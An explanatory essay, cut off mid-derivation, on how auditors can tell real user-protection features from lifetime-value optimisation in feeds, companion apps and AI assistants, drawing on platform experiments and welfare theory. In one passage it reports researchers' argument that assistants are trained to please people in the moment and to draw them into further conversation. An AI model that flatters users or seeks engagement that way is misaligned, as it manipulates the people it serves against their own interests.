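# Telling genuine user protection apart from lifetime-value optimisation in AI products

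## What are lifetime value, retention and user welfare?

Many digital products include protective features, such as reminders to take a break, caps on notifications and feeds with less clickbait, which their makers present as reducing harm to users. Such a feature may improve users' lives, raise the maker's income by keeping users as customers for longer, or do both. An auditor judging the firm has to work out which of these effects the feature has and which the firm intended.

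The question comes up in three types of product. Recommender systems, such as the feeds of Instagram and YouTube, rank a large stock of posts or videos for each person. Companion apps offer a chatbot mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are chatbots that people use for almost anything, from writing code to getting advice about a marriage.

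Suppose a subscription app adds a reminder that interrupts people after forty minutes and suggests they stop. Six months later, users report feeling better and fewer of them cancel. These results show very little about the firm's aims, because the reminder would have been worth building either for a firm that cared only about its users or for one that cared only about profit and had correctly guessed that contented people keep paying.

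### Engagement, retention and lifetime value

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what specialists from seven large content platforms agreed on at a workshop. It defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or a minute of watching. Retention is whether users keep choosing to come back to the platform, measured for instance by counting daily or monthly active users. The two usually move together, but not always. When YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone in 2012 and began to count watch time as well, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

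Lifetime value (LTV) turns retention into money. It is the total profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship, with later profit discounted. Let m be the monthly margin, meaning what the customer brings in each month after costs, and let r be monthly retention, the chance that someone who pays this month pays again next month. The customer pays m now, pays again next month with probability r, pays the month after that with probability r², and so on. Without discounting, the sum is

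LTV = m + mr + mr² + … = m / (1 − r)

With a monthly margin of $10 and retention of 0.90, a customer is worth $100, or ten months of margin on average. If the break reminder cuts the margin to $9, because people spend less time in the app and buy fewer extras, but raises retention to 0.92, LTV becomes 9 / 0.08, or $112.50. The firm gives up a tenth of its monthly margin per customer, but LTV rises by 12.5%. Retention of 0.91 would have been enough to break even.

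A firm that didn't care about its users at all would still ship this feature. The formula also doesn't account for why retention rose. If the firm had instead put the cancel button behind a dozen screens, and the extra complaints had cost it a dollar per customer each month, both inputs would have been the same and the result would still have been $112.50.

Discounting changes the size of the gain more than its direction. The online textbook chapter *Customer Lifetime Value* gives the general form, which with a monthly discount rate d reads

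LTV = m(1 + d) / (1 + d − r)

At a discount rate of 1% a month, the two customers are worth $91.82 and $101.00. The second customer's advantage disappears only when the rate reaches 10% a month, where each is worth $55. To use that rate, a firm would have to value a dollar received in a year at less than a third of a dollar today. The values also depend on when payments are assumed to arrive. The Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* entry assumes that the first payment arrives at the end of the first period, which gives $90 and $103.50 before discounting.

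The assumption of constant retention is a bigger weakness. *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)* (Fader and Hardie, 2017) follows 1,000 customers on annual contracts worth $100 a year. After the first year 631 renew, and 468, 382 and 326 remain after the next three renewals, so the renewal rate climbs from 63% to 85%. The textbook chapter attributes this kind of rise to sorting, because the people likely to leave have already left. With the first-year renewal rate and Fader and Hardie's 10% annual discount rate, the simple formula would value a new customer at about $235. Their model, which lets retention rise, gives $362. Hardly any customer is worth that figure, since about 37% leave after one year and are worth $100 each. An auditor should be wary of a claim that a feature raised average LTV. The gain may come from a small group who stay for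 years, and the average does not show whether the feature protected those people or merely kept them from leaving.

### Three accounts of user welfare

User welfare is how well the user's life goes, as distinct from how much the person uses the product or pays for it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sets out the standard three-way division. For hedonists it is felt experience, the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when its owner's desires come true, and the more careful versions look to what people want for their lives as a whole when they know the relevant facts. On an objective list theory, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. (*Positive Alignment* (2026), which brings these theories to the design of AI,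 adds a fourth, the excellent exercise of human capacities. The encyclopedia treats that as one kind of objective list.)

Careful versions of the desire theory exist because of cases like one from Derek Parfit. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free and endless supply. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone has to start. The case bears directly on retention, because someone who used a product this way would count as an active user every day.

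Ordinary cases are less stark. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who enjoys scrolling through social media while knowing that it does them no good in the long term. Similarly, a student might open a video app at eleven at night, when she had meant to be asleep, and spend an hour trading clips with an old friend who has moved abroad and whom she rarely talks to otherwise. She enjoys nearly all the clips, but the next day she is tired and still thinks she should have been asleep by eleven.

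The hour was good by felt experience, at least while it lasted, but bad by her preferences on reflection. An objective list has to weigh friendship against health, and someone who ranks friendship high could call the hour well spent even though she regrets it. Without the friend, the hour would be bad on the objective list, though she may enjoy the clips just as much. A break reminder at half past eleven would help her on one account and might hurt her on the other two. There is no neutral way to say that the reminder "improved her welfare", so auditors have to name the account they are using.

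The app's log cannot show which account is right, because it would record the same sixty minutes of watching and the same likes in either case. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives an example of the same problem. A user puts on music while working. Calm music would help the user work, but a favourite artist's songs keep the user listening for longer and earn the platform more. On another evening, with no work to do, the same user may want those songs.

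User welfare also depends on what the time would otherwise have gone to. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) define the welfare effect of a recommended outing as its benefit minus the cost of getting there, then ask separately whether the person had a better option. A restaurant across town can be worth the drive and still leave someone worse off than a nearby café would have. They had to study this in simulation because nobody can observe what the user would have done without the recommendation.

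Firms sometimes describe measures of engagement in the language of welfare. In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022), Lada, Liu and colleagues at Facebook set out to maximise a discounted sum, over all future visits, of how much users like what they see. This sum has the same form as LTV, with satisfaction in place of margin. But their model assumes that people reveal their satisfaction by liking and commenting, and the method they deployed in Facebook's feed favours creators who post more when they receive such engagement. In the experiment behind it, they showed the posts of a random 2% of creators more widely, and those creators received 26% more likes and posted 0.19% more. Neither figure measures whether anyone's life went better.

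### A/B tests and holdouts

Firms learn what a feature does mostly by experiment. In an A/B test, the firm randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one group the feature, such as a break reminder, and compares the groups afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference in cancellations too large to be chance is an effect of the reminder. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. It reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

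LTV builds up over years, so firms extrapolate. A common shortcut is to measure how a product change affects the metric they care about, such as daily use, after a week and use that to predict the effect after six months. Participants in the workshop found this method hard to improve on. They also thought effects rarely change sign over time, but their exceptions included changes to content quality, which some protective features make.

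The break reminder shows how a short test can mislead. Customers on a monthly plan decide once a month whether to renew. In a two-week test, the lost margin would show up almost at once, but only about half of the customers would reach a renewal date. A feature worth $12.50 per customer could easily look like a loss. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem with 30-day renewals.

A holdout deals with this by keeping a change from a random group of users for months or years. Some holdouts withhold a single feature, while others withhold every new feature, as with the long-running group in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026). An auditor needs to know which kind a firm has, because a holdout from all new features measures the combined effect of a year's launches and cannot isolate that of the reminder. Engineers have to maintain the old version, and some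 users miss out on improvements, so firms tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes.

### Four levels of objective

A firm may target a metric at one level of decision-making and not use it at the others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objectives: topline, holdback, launch and value function. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to a sentence that platforms often use.

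| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics | What "we do not optimise for time spent" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether the company or a team has met its targets | Daily active users, revenue, views of content that breaks the rules | Nobody has a target for minutes |
| Holdout goal | What a team's launches achieved over 6–12 months, compared with a holdout | Changes in views, daily active users, quality | Teams get no credit for added minutes |
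| Launch criterion | Whether a tested feature goes out, usually after 1–2 weeks | Changes in clicks, views, quality | A fall in minutes does not count against a launch |
| Ranking weight | Which items appear at the top of the feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality | Predicted watch time has no weight |

A feed's core ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of predictions, such as how likely a user is to click or comment, and the full version often has hundreds of further terms. A ranking weight is the number that sets how much each prediction counts. A company could drop time spent from every team's goals and say it no longer optimises for it, but the feed still would if the formula kept a large weight on predicted watch time.

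A firm can also optimise a feed for time spent without including watch time in its formula. Suppose it releases a change only if the change increases the minutes people spend on the feed. Fifty launches in a year, each adding 0.1%, would raise time spent by about 5%. Even a weaker rule, that minutes must not fall, would block any effective break reminder, since such a reminder would reduce time spent.

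Meta's recent court cases are partly about this ambiguity. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a congressional hearing in 2024 that the company did not give its teams the goal of maximising time spent (Aletihad, *Zuckerberg says Meta no longer designs apps to maximise screentime*, 2026). In a deposition that jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026, he said that time spent had been a major engagement goal but that the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017 (Lee, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, 2026). At a trial in Los Angeles, however, the plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2022 document of Instagram "milestones", which projected that average use would grow from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's account of what the milestones were, according to KVIA and the Daily Journal.

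A projection is not necessarily a target, so the testimony and the document could both be accurate about company goals. Neither reveals much about the lower levels. On launch criteria, a former Meta data scientist told an Oakland jury that the company rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its core metrics, as reported in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026). If time spent was one of those metrics, Meta was still using it to decide launches, whatever its teams' goals were. Cunningham and colleagues, who count watch time as engagement, found that most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement.

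Companion apps and assistants may have no feed to rank, so the lowest level differs for them. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that the counterpart of a ranking change is an adjustment to the language model or to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Anderson and colleagues argue that developers already push assistants towards pleasing people in the moment, by training them on which of two replies a rater prefers and by setting retention targets that reward further conversation. A developer with no goal for minutes of chat could still choose, in each test, the version that brought the most people back the next day.

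## When does protecting users also raise long-run revenue?

The break reminder in the earlier example cost the firm a dollar a month per customer, and the firm recovered that through renewals. Large platforms have long argued that their real decisions follow the same pattern. Facebook testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2021 that pursuing short-term engagement was not in its long-term interest, according to a senator's follow-up question that Meta (2023) answered in writing. Experiments at Facebook and YouTube give this claim some support, but they are old, they mostly measure use rather than revenue, and most accounts of them come from the firms.

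### Early losses and later gains

In the longest of these experiments, Facebook removed many of the quality terms from its feed formula for a random group of users. Quality terms push down posts that score badly on a fixed standard, whoever is looking at them. The most important of those removed were the terms against clickbait and "ads farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, and its impressions (the number of posts people saw) were up by about 0.4%. After two years, it was less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a 2019 internal Facebook document and the second from a 2023 book, and they give no figure for the second.

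A team that judged launches by a month of impressions would have dropped the quality terms. Meta still runs holdouts on its safety work, but the ones it described in March 2026 only delay enforcement on a small share of rule-breaking content, for at most 28 days, so they could not detect an effect on users that took two years to appear.

The gain came sooner at YouTube. In 2015 the company noticed tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began ranking them lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a holdout group. These figures come from Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of YouTube's recommendations, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite from a 2017 book. In its own 2021 account, YouTube reported that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months and did not mention the early fall.

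The best-known case, YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2012, fits the pattern less well. YouTube had earlier set its algorithm to maximise clicks, which according to Business Insider left people hopping between videos. When it added watch time to the system, views fell by 20% at once, by YouTube's account. But Meyerson, in *YouTube Now*, told video makers in 2012 that total viewing time had risen immediately and kept rising. So the switch caused a loss only by the old metric.

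A cleaner product can also raise revenue by appealing to advertisers, even without increasing use. YouTube says many advertisers refuse to appear next to borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, so each view of one is a lost chance to earn revenue. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a "quality watch time" metric, and that the changes were meant to favour videos more palatable to advertisers and to ward off criticism that the service was addictive. Demoting borderline videos could therefore raise revenue even if YouTube never regained the lost viewing.

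### Why use recovers

A short test captures what a practice earns immediately but misses the losses it causes later. Notifications are the simplest example, because people can turn them off. Yan points out in *Push Notifications* that an unwelcome notification may lead someone to disable them all, uninstall the app or stop paying attention, and the firm then permanently loses that way of reaching them.

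Suppose an app gets six extra visits a month from each user by sending three notifications a day, and would get three by sending one. In a one-month test, the busier schedule produces about twice as many extra visits. But suppose 8% of its users switch notifications off each month, against 2% on the quieter schedule. The undiscounted lifetime-value formula divides monthly margin by the monthly loss rate. Using visits instead of margin, it gives 75 extra visits per user (6 / 0.08) for the busier schedule and 150 (3 / 0.02) for the quieter one. The quieter schedule's monthly visits take about eleven months to catch up, and hardly any A/B test runs that long.

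Instagram found notifications that it could drop without any such wait. The app used to send a daily digest of new stories to the people most likely to click on it, and many of them would have opened Instagram anyway. As Meta (2022) describes the fix, engineers dropped half of the digests at random and used the results to train a model that estimates what each one adds:

value of sending = P(active | digest sent) − P(active | digest dropped)

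A heavy user might have a 0.97 chance of being active without the digest and 0.98 with it, while a lapsed user might have a 0.22 chance without it and 0.30 with it. The click model would tend to pick the heavy user, but the new model picks the lapsed user because the digest raises their chance of being active by eight times as much. Instagram sent substantially fewer digests with the new model than with the click model and saw no decline in engagement.

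Meta presents the result as a better experience for users, and for the heavy user it may well be. But the model keeps the notifications that most affect whether people open the app. If the second person had pulled away from the app on purpose, to sleep more or finish a thesis, a firm that cared about them would drop their digest first.

In 2025 Meta described a further cut, this time to repetitive notifications. The system multiplies each notification's score by a penalty for every way in which it resembles recent ones. With a penalty of 0.4 for the same friend and 0.3 for the same format, a notification that repeats both keeps 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of its score. Instagram now sends fewer notifications a day, and people click on a larger share of them. The higher click rate is weak evidence, because dropping the notifications people click least raises the rate even if total clicks fall. If an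 app gets 10 clicks from 100 notifications, its click rate is 10%. If it drops the worst 50 and loses 2 clicks, the rate rises to 16%. Meta's stated worry that repetitive notifications come to feel like spam, and that people then disable them, is more informative.

Fatigue and lost trust are harder to detect in logs than disabled notifications. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies "tolerance", in which someone keeps watching or browsing after realising that they don't want the item. Most recommenders would record this as a success. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents associated these episodes with wasted time, frustration and less trust in the platform. The researchers then changed how a video platform with millions of users labelled such views in its training data, so that they no longer counted as ordinary interest.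 Next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%, the best result from several deployments. Next-day retention doesn't measure whether trust recovered, but the increase is consistent with the older Facebook and YouTube results.

### Two answers on advertising

People can't switch most ads off, but they can learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) summarises experiments in which Google's search team measured this "ads blindness" and its opposite, users learning to pay more attention to ads. To separate what users had learned from the direct effect of showing them more or fewer ads, the team gave one group of browsers the usual ads and another group a changed selection for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the two groups had seen before.

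This design gives no answer until the experiment ends, so the team added a second comparison. Each day it showed the changed ads to a new random set of browsers that had otherwise seen the usual ads, and compared them with the group that had been seeing the changed ads from the start. Both groups saw the same ads that day and differed only in which ads they had seen before. Over the weeks, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) explain in *Focus on the Long-Term* that this change came from the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

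Google went on to cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked there, say this was good for both users and the business, but give no figures. To see how it could be, suppose a results page has four ads, which 3%, 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of searchers click. Removing the bottom two ads halves the ad load but loses only a tenth of the clicks. If people learn that the remaining ads are worth a look and click them 11% more often, then at the same price per click Google's revenue returns to its earlier level.

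Facebook's users seem to give it much less reason to limit ads. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Americans who installed a browser extension. For six weeks the extension only recorded their activity. It then began hiding nearly all Facebook ads for a random group, which cut that group's ad load by 82%. Over the next six weeks, the group spent 6% more time on the site and looked at 9% more content, and the effect was still small after nineteen weeks. If Facebook had made this cut itself, it would have shown them about a fifth as many ads, and each ad would have had to earn about five times as much to keep revenue the same.

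One might suspect that nineteen weeks is too short, as one month was for the quality terms. On the music service Pandora, a 21-month experiment showed listeners to be three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long one would have suggested. But Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads since 2013, and Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to look at the long run. In a week of March 2022, people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who had hardly ever seen one there. Even after years, then, the response is modest. (The Pandora study also turned up a less comfortable result. More ads pushed some listeners into buying a subscription, so a firm with a paid tier can earn more by making the free one worse.)

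Google's result and Facebook's are compatible. Google could gain from extra clicks on the ads it kept, and an extension that hides nearly every ad can't test for that. In a second arm of the study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which is closer to Google's case, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced them with ads Facebook had picked for other people. Clicks on ads fell, and time on the site fell by 13% in the long run, so badly matched ads reduced people's use of Facebook more than plentiful ads did.

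On this evidence, protecting users raises long-run revenue when people notice what is bothering them and respond in a way that costs the firm money. Clickbait, spammy notifications and bad search ads all seem to provoke this response. A firm that thinks only about revenue has little reason to lighten a burden that people put up with.

### Ranking for retention directly

A firm can try to predict which parts of its feed bring people back, and rank by that prediction, instead of waiting two years to find out. Retention itself is a poor training signal because the return visit comes late and nobody can tell which of the hundred posts before it was responsible. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest, where people browse and save images, gets around this problem. The team looks for behaviour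 within a session that correlates with later retention, which it calls "downstream rewards", and trains the ranking model to bring about more of it.

To find that behaviour, the team first took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks and tried to predict, from what they did on a given day, who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Only about 4% were. Given one person who made this change and one who did not, the team's model correctly identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time. After the team adjusted for how much content each person had seen, clicking on Pins and browsing many topics were associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, though both had looked like good signs before the adjustment. Saving Pins and moving from one Pin to related ones, which Pinterest's engineers call a "rabbit hole", remained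 good signs.

From these findings the team built three rewards. The main one gives a Pin credit for what people do later in the same session:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the first action after the Pin, r₂ that of the second, and so on, while γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Suppose a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. If someone opens a Pin and then saves others at the second and fifth steps, the first Pin scores 0.9 + 0.66, or about 1.56. The sum has the same form as lifetime value but covers only a single visit.

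Pinterest's ranking formula then weights each Pin's predicted downstream rewards as well as the predicted immediate responses. The team searched for weights that raised retention-related metrics while holding immediate engagement steady. For the third reward, it instead doubled the weight of the relevant examples in training. It then tested each reward on the home feed, using 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks.

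| Reward | What it favours or penalises | Change in "successful" sessions | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Favours Pins that lead to later downloads or screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Shallow taps | Penalises Pins that people open and abandon within a second or less, with no useful action afterwards | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | Favours Pins that people engage with and that are unlike anything in their established interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

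A session counts as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a download. That alone is weak evidence that the visit did the person any good.

The team's first penalty for shallow taps used a one-second cutoff for everybody. The home feed's totals improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement trended down among less regular users. The team then lowered the cutoff for those users to half a second and adjusted the weights. In a month-long test of the new version, daily and weekly use trended up among both regular and less regular users, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

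Pinterest's team chose this penalty by the same method, and for the same purpose, as the reward for longer sessions, yet the company could truthfully advertise it as protection from disappointing content. A cleaner feed is therefore poor evidence that a firm is trying to improve its users' welfare.

### Does more use mean that users are better off?

In 2012 Meyerson wrote that if people watch more YouTube, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Nine years later, in a post for YouTube, Goodrow partly withdrew this claim, conceding that not all watch time is equal and giving late nights spent watching random videos as a personal example. By then YouTube had begun to count separately the time people spent on videos they rated highly in surveys.

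Academics also infer satisfaction from usage. Kinni (2024), in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, reports on an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang with nearly three million users of an American search engine. For two months, the engine moved 17% of the most prominent ads to less visible places for half of the users, and those users then searched less. Sahni says the researchers assumed that people use a product more when they like it, and so concluded that people liked the engine less with fewer ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the study as showing that users who saw more ads "expressed higher satisfaction", although those users had only searched more.

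Facebook's ad-free group allows a more direct check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 53,166 people in 13 countries a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a small share of the offers. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. People without ads therefore spent about 10% more time on Facebook but did not value it measurably more. In the browser-extension study, hiding the ads raised time on the site and making them less relevant lowered it, but neither changed the amount people would accept to leave Facebook for four weeks.

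The holdout survey could reliably detect only a difference of about $3.18 a month or more, and five of its seven authors were current or former Meta employees. The amount someone would accept to give up a product measures desire, not how well their life is going, so Parfit's drug would score highly. These valuations still show that a change can shift time spent by several percent without a detectable change in how much people value the product.

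The same doubt applies to the recoveries at Facebook and YouTube. Higher activity after two years may mean that people had come to trust a feed with less clickbait, or that a less irritating feed more easily became a habit. Zou and colleagues note that people return to products out of habit or for lack of alternatives. Both explanations can be true. For example, a casino that removes pickpockets protects its customers, who may then stay longer and lose more money gambling.

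The experiments that outsiders hear about are also a selected sample. A company is unlikely to announce on its engineering blog that a change helped users but permanently reduced its audience. Facebook's quality holdout is a partial exception, since the early figure comes from a leaked document, but someone still had to select it. Selection also happens inside the firm, before anyone writes up the results. Pinterest's team reworked its penalty until it got the retention figures it wanted, and a team that could not do so would probably have dropped the feature.

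Lost use does not always return. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that groups of users kept on roughly chronological feeds spent less time and came back less often for months or years. In a 2020 experiment, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. They were not clearly better for anyone, because the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook. But if some protective features do lower use permanently, they would rarely reach the public record, so we would expect to see about a handful of published recoveries whether or not use usually recovers.

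## When do user welfare and long-run revenue come apart?

Removing clickbait or spammy notifications can raise long-run revenue because annoyed users spend less or leave. But people may keep using a product that is bad for them because of habit or because their friends use it. The few people it harms most may also be the customers who bring in the most revenue. And some harm appears only after a customer has left, or falls on people who were never customers. In these cases a firm can lose money by protecting people, even in the long run.

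### Habit and weak self-control

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could take this as a request for more, but the guest may be hoping the host will move the bowl away.

Their model splits a user in two. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next post or video whenever the last one appealed to it. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. While System 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and after each item there is a probability q that it wants to go on. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once System 2 has had enough, the person stays for as long as System 1 remains engaged. Each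 item engages System 1 with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". The averages for one visit are

items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the rest. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the person wants ten items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit to the user |
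|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, System 2 expects a visit to leave the user worse off, so the user stops opening the app. Engagement therefore rises steadily with moreishness and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform varies only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

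The platform could also have reached an average of 20 items by improving its content, with p at zero and q at 0.95, and the net benefit to the person would then be 20. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone. In the model, the platform wants its users to be happy but wrongly takes long sessions as a sign of happiness, so an auditor who finds users in the second-to-last row has not yet found a bad motive.

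In this model, a break reminder lowers p by interrupting System 1. If it took p from 0.9 to 0.8, the person would watch 14 items instead of 19, and the net benefit would rise from 1 to 6. A firm that earns money on each item would lose about a quarter of its revenue. But if p had risen to 0.92, the same reminder would win back someone who had quit. A firm interested only in use would want a reminder just strong enough to keep people from quitting. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator meant mainly for reducing addiction, but adds that a platform could use it on adults to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout".

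Even a platform that understood its users perfectly would face a conflict. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every option an enrichment value e, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value t. People choose the option with the highest score:

score = λe + (1 − λ)t

λ is the weight a person puts on enrichment when choosing, and their options include activities off the platform. Take a student with λ = 0.4 on the night before an exam. Studying (e = 9, t = 2) scores 4.8, a documentary (e = 7, t = 3) scores 4.6, and a comedy clip (e = 3, t = 8) scores 6.0. She watches the clip if the platform offers it, and studies if the platform offers only the documentary or nothing. On a free evening, when her alternative is scrolling through another app (e = 1, t = 6, score 4.0), the platform serves her best by offering the documentary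 without the clip.

The recommender that Anwar and colleagues design would do this on both evenings, because it maximises the enrichment of what the person ends up doing, on the platform or off it. A firm that sells viewing time gains nothing by sending her back to her books. (The model fits services where people pick a film or video better than it fits feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.)

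Experiments suggest that people use social media more than they would like. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran one with about 2,000 American adults, covering Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and three other apps (*Digital addiction*, 2026). One group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group, which is a sign of habit.

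Another group got a tool for limiting their own daily use. They had no financial reason to use it, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could simply decide to stop.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate may not carry over to today's apps, because short video has grown a lot since 2020. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect. But if the figure is roughly right, a platform that helped everyone eliminate this use would have nearly a third less user time to sell to advertisers.

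### Friends, heavy users and outsiders

Someone with perfect self-control may still stay on a platform they wish did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The price students named depended heavily on who else would be leaving.

| Who gives up the app | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
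|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| The student, with other participants also asked to leave | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app. Among users who wished their app gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Asked more directly, however, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. College students may also care more than most people about what their classmates post. Still, the researchers found no trap when they asked the same questions about a maps app, which has no social side.

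A student in this position doesn't cancel, so the firm keeps her revenue. A break reminder does little for her because her friends keep posting while she is away. She might benefit if the feed closed for the whole campus at midnight, but the platform would lose every student's late-night use.

Overuse also varies widely between people. In the 2020 experiment, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, more than an hour for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. By those figures, fewer than a third of participants account for at least about half of the unwanted minutes.

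Revenue can be even more uneven when people can spend without limit. Suppose an app sells message credits to 100 customers, of whom 95 spend $1 a month and five spend $100. Those five provide $500 of the app's $595 monthly revenue. If some of them are lonely or unwell and regret what they spend, a monthly cap of $20 would protect them but cut revenue by $400, or about two-thirds. The improvement would barely show up in a satisfaction survey of all 100 customers, because the cap would affect only five.

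Outsiders can't easily tell how close real companion apps come to this. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) scanned 110 platforms using web data from early 2025. They found revenue figures of any kind for only 20% of the companies whose companions combine purposes such as friendship and romance, and for about 4% of those whose companions are mainly for romance or sex.

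Harms that take years to appear hardly enter lifetime value. At a monthly retention of 0.90, about 2% of customers are still paying after three years. Even if damage to their sleep or schoolwork then drove every one of them away, the firm would lose only about 2% of what a new customer is worth. Harm that appears after a customer has left costs the firm nothing, unless a court or regulator makes it pay. (In March 2026, as Allcott and colleagues note, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and set damages at $6 million.)

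A product can also make people who never use it worse off. When Bursztyn and colleagues included students who did not use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to have it switched off across campus rose from $24 to $43. Retention measures exclude these people because they were never customers.

### Where a profit-maximising firm stops

A firm that builds a protective feature must also choose its dose, such as how early a time limit starts and how hard it is to dismiss. The break reminder from the earlier example, which we'll call a dose of 1, cut the monthly margin from $10 to $9 and the share of customers lost each month from 10% to 8%. Suppose each further step costs another dollar of margin. Suppose also that half of the original cancellations are unrelated to overuse, and that each step prevents 40% of the remaining overuse-related ones. The welfare scores below are invented,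 with each step helping less than the one before.

| Dose | Monthly margin | Customers lost per month | LTV | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | 10.0% | $100.0 | 0 |
| 1 | $9 | 8.0% | $112.5 | 10 |
| 2 | $8 | 6.8% | $117.6 | 18 |
| 3 | $7 | 6.1% | $115.1 | 24 |
| 4 | $6 | 5.6% | $106.2 | 28 |
| 5 | $5 | 5.4% | $92.8 | 30 |

LTV rises and then falls, while welfare keeps rising. To see where the firm stops, write m(d) for the margin at dose d and c(d) for the share of customers lost each month, which is 1 − r. Then LTV is m(d) / c(d), and it peaks where

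m′(d) / m(d) = c′(d) / c(d)

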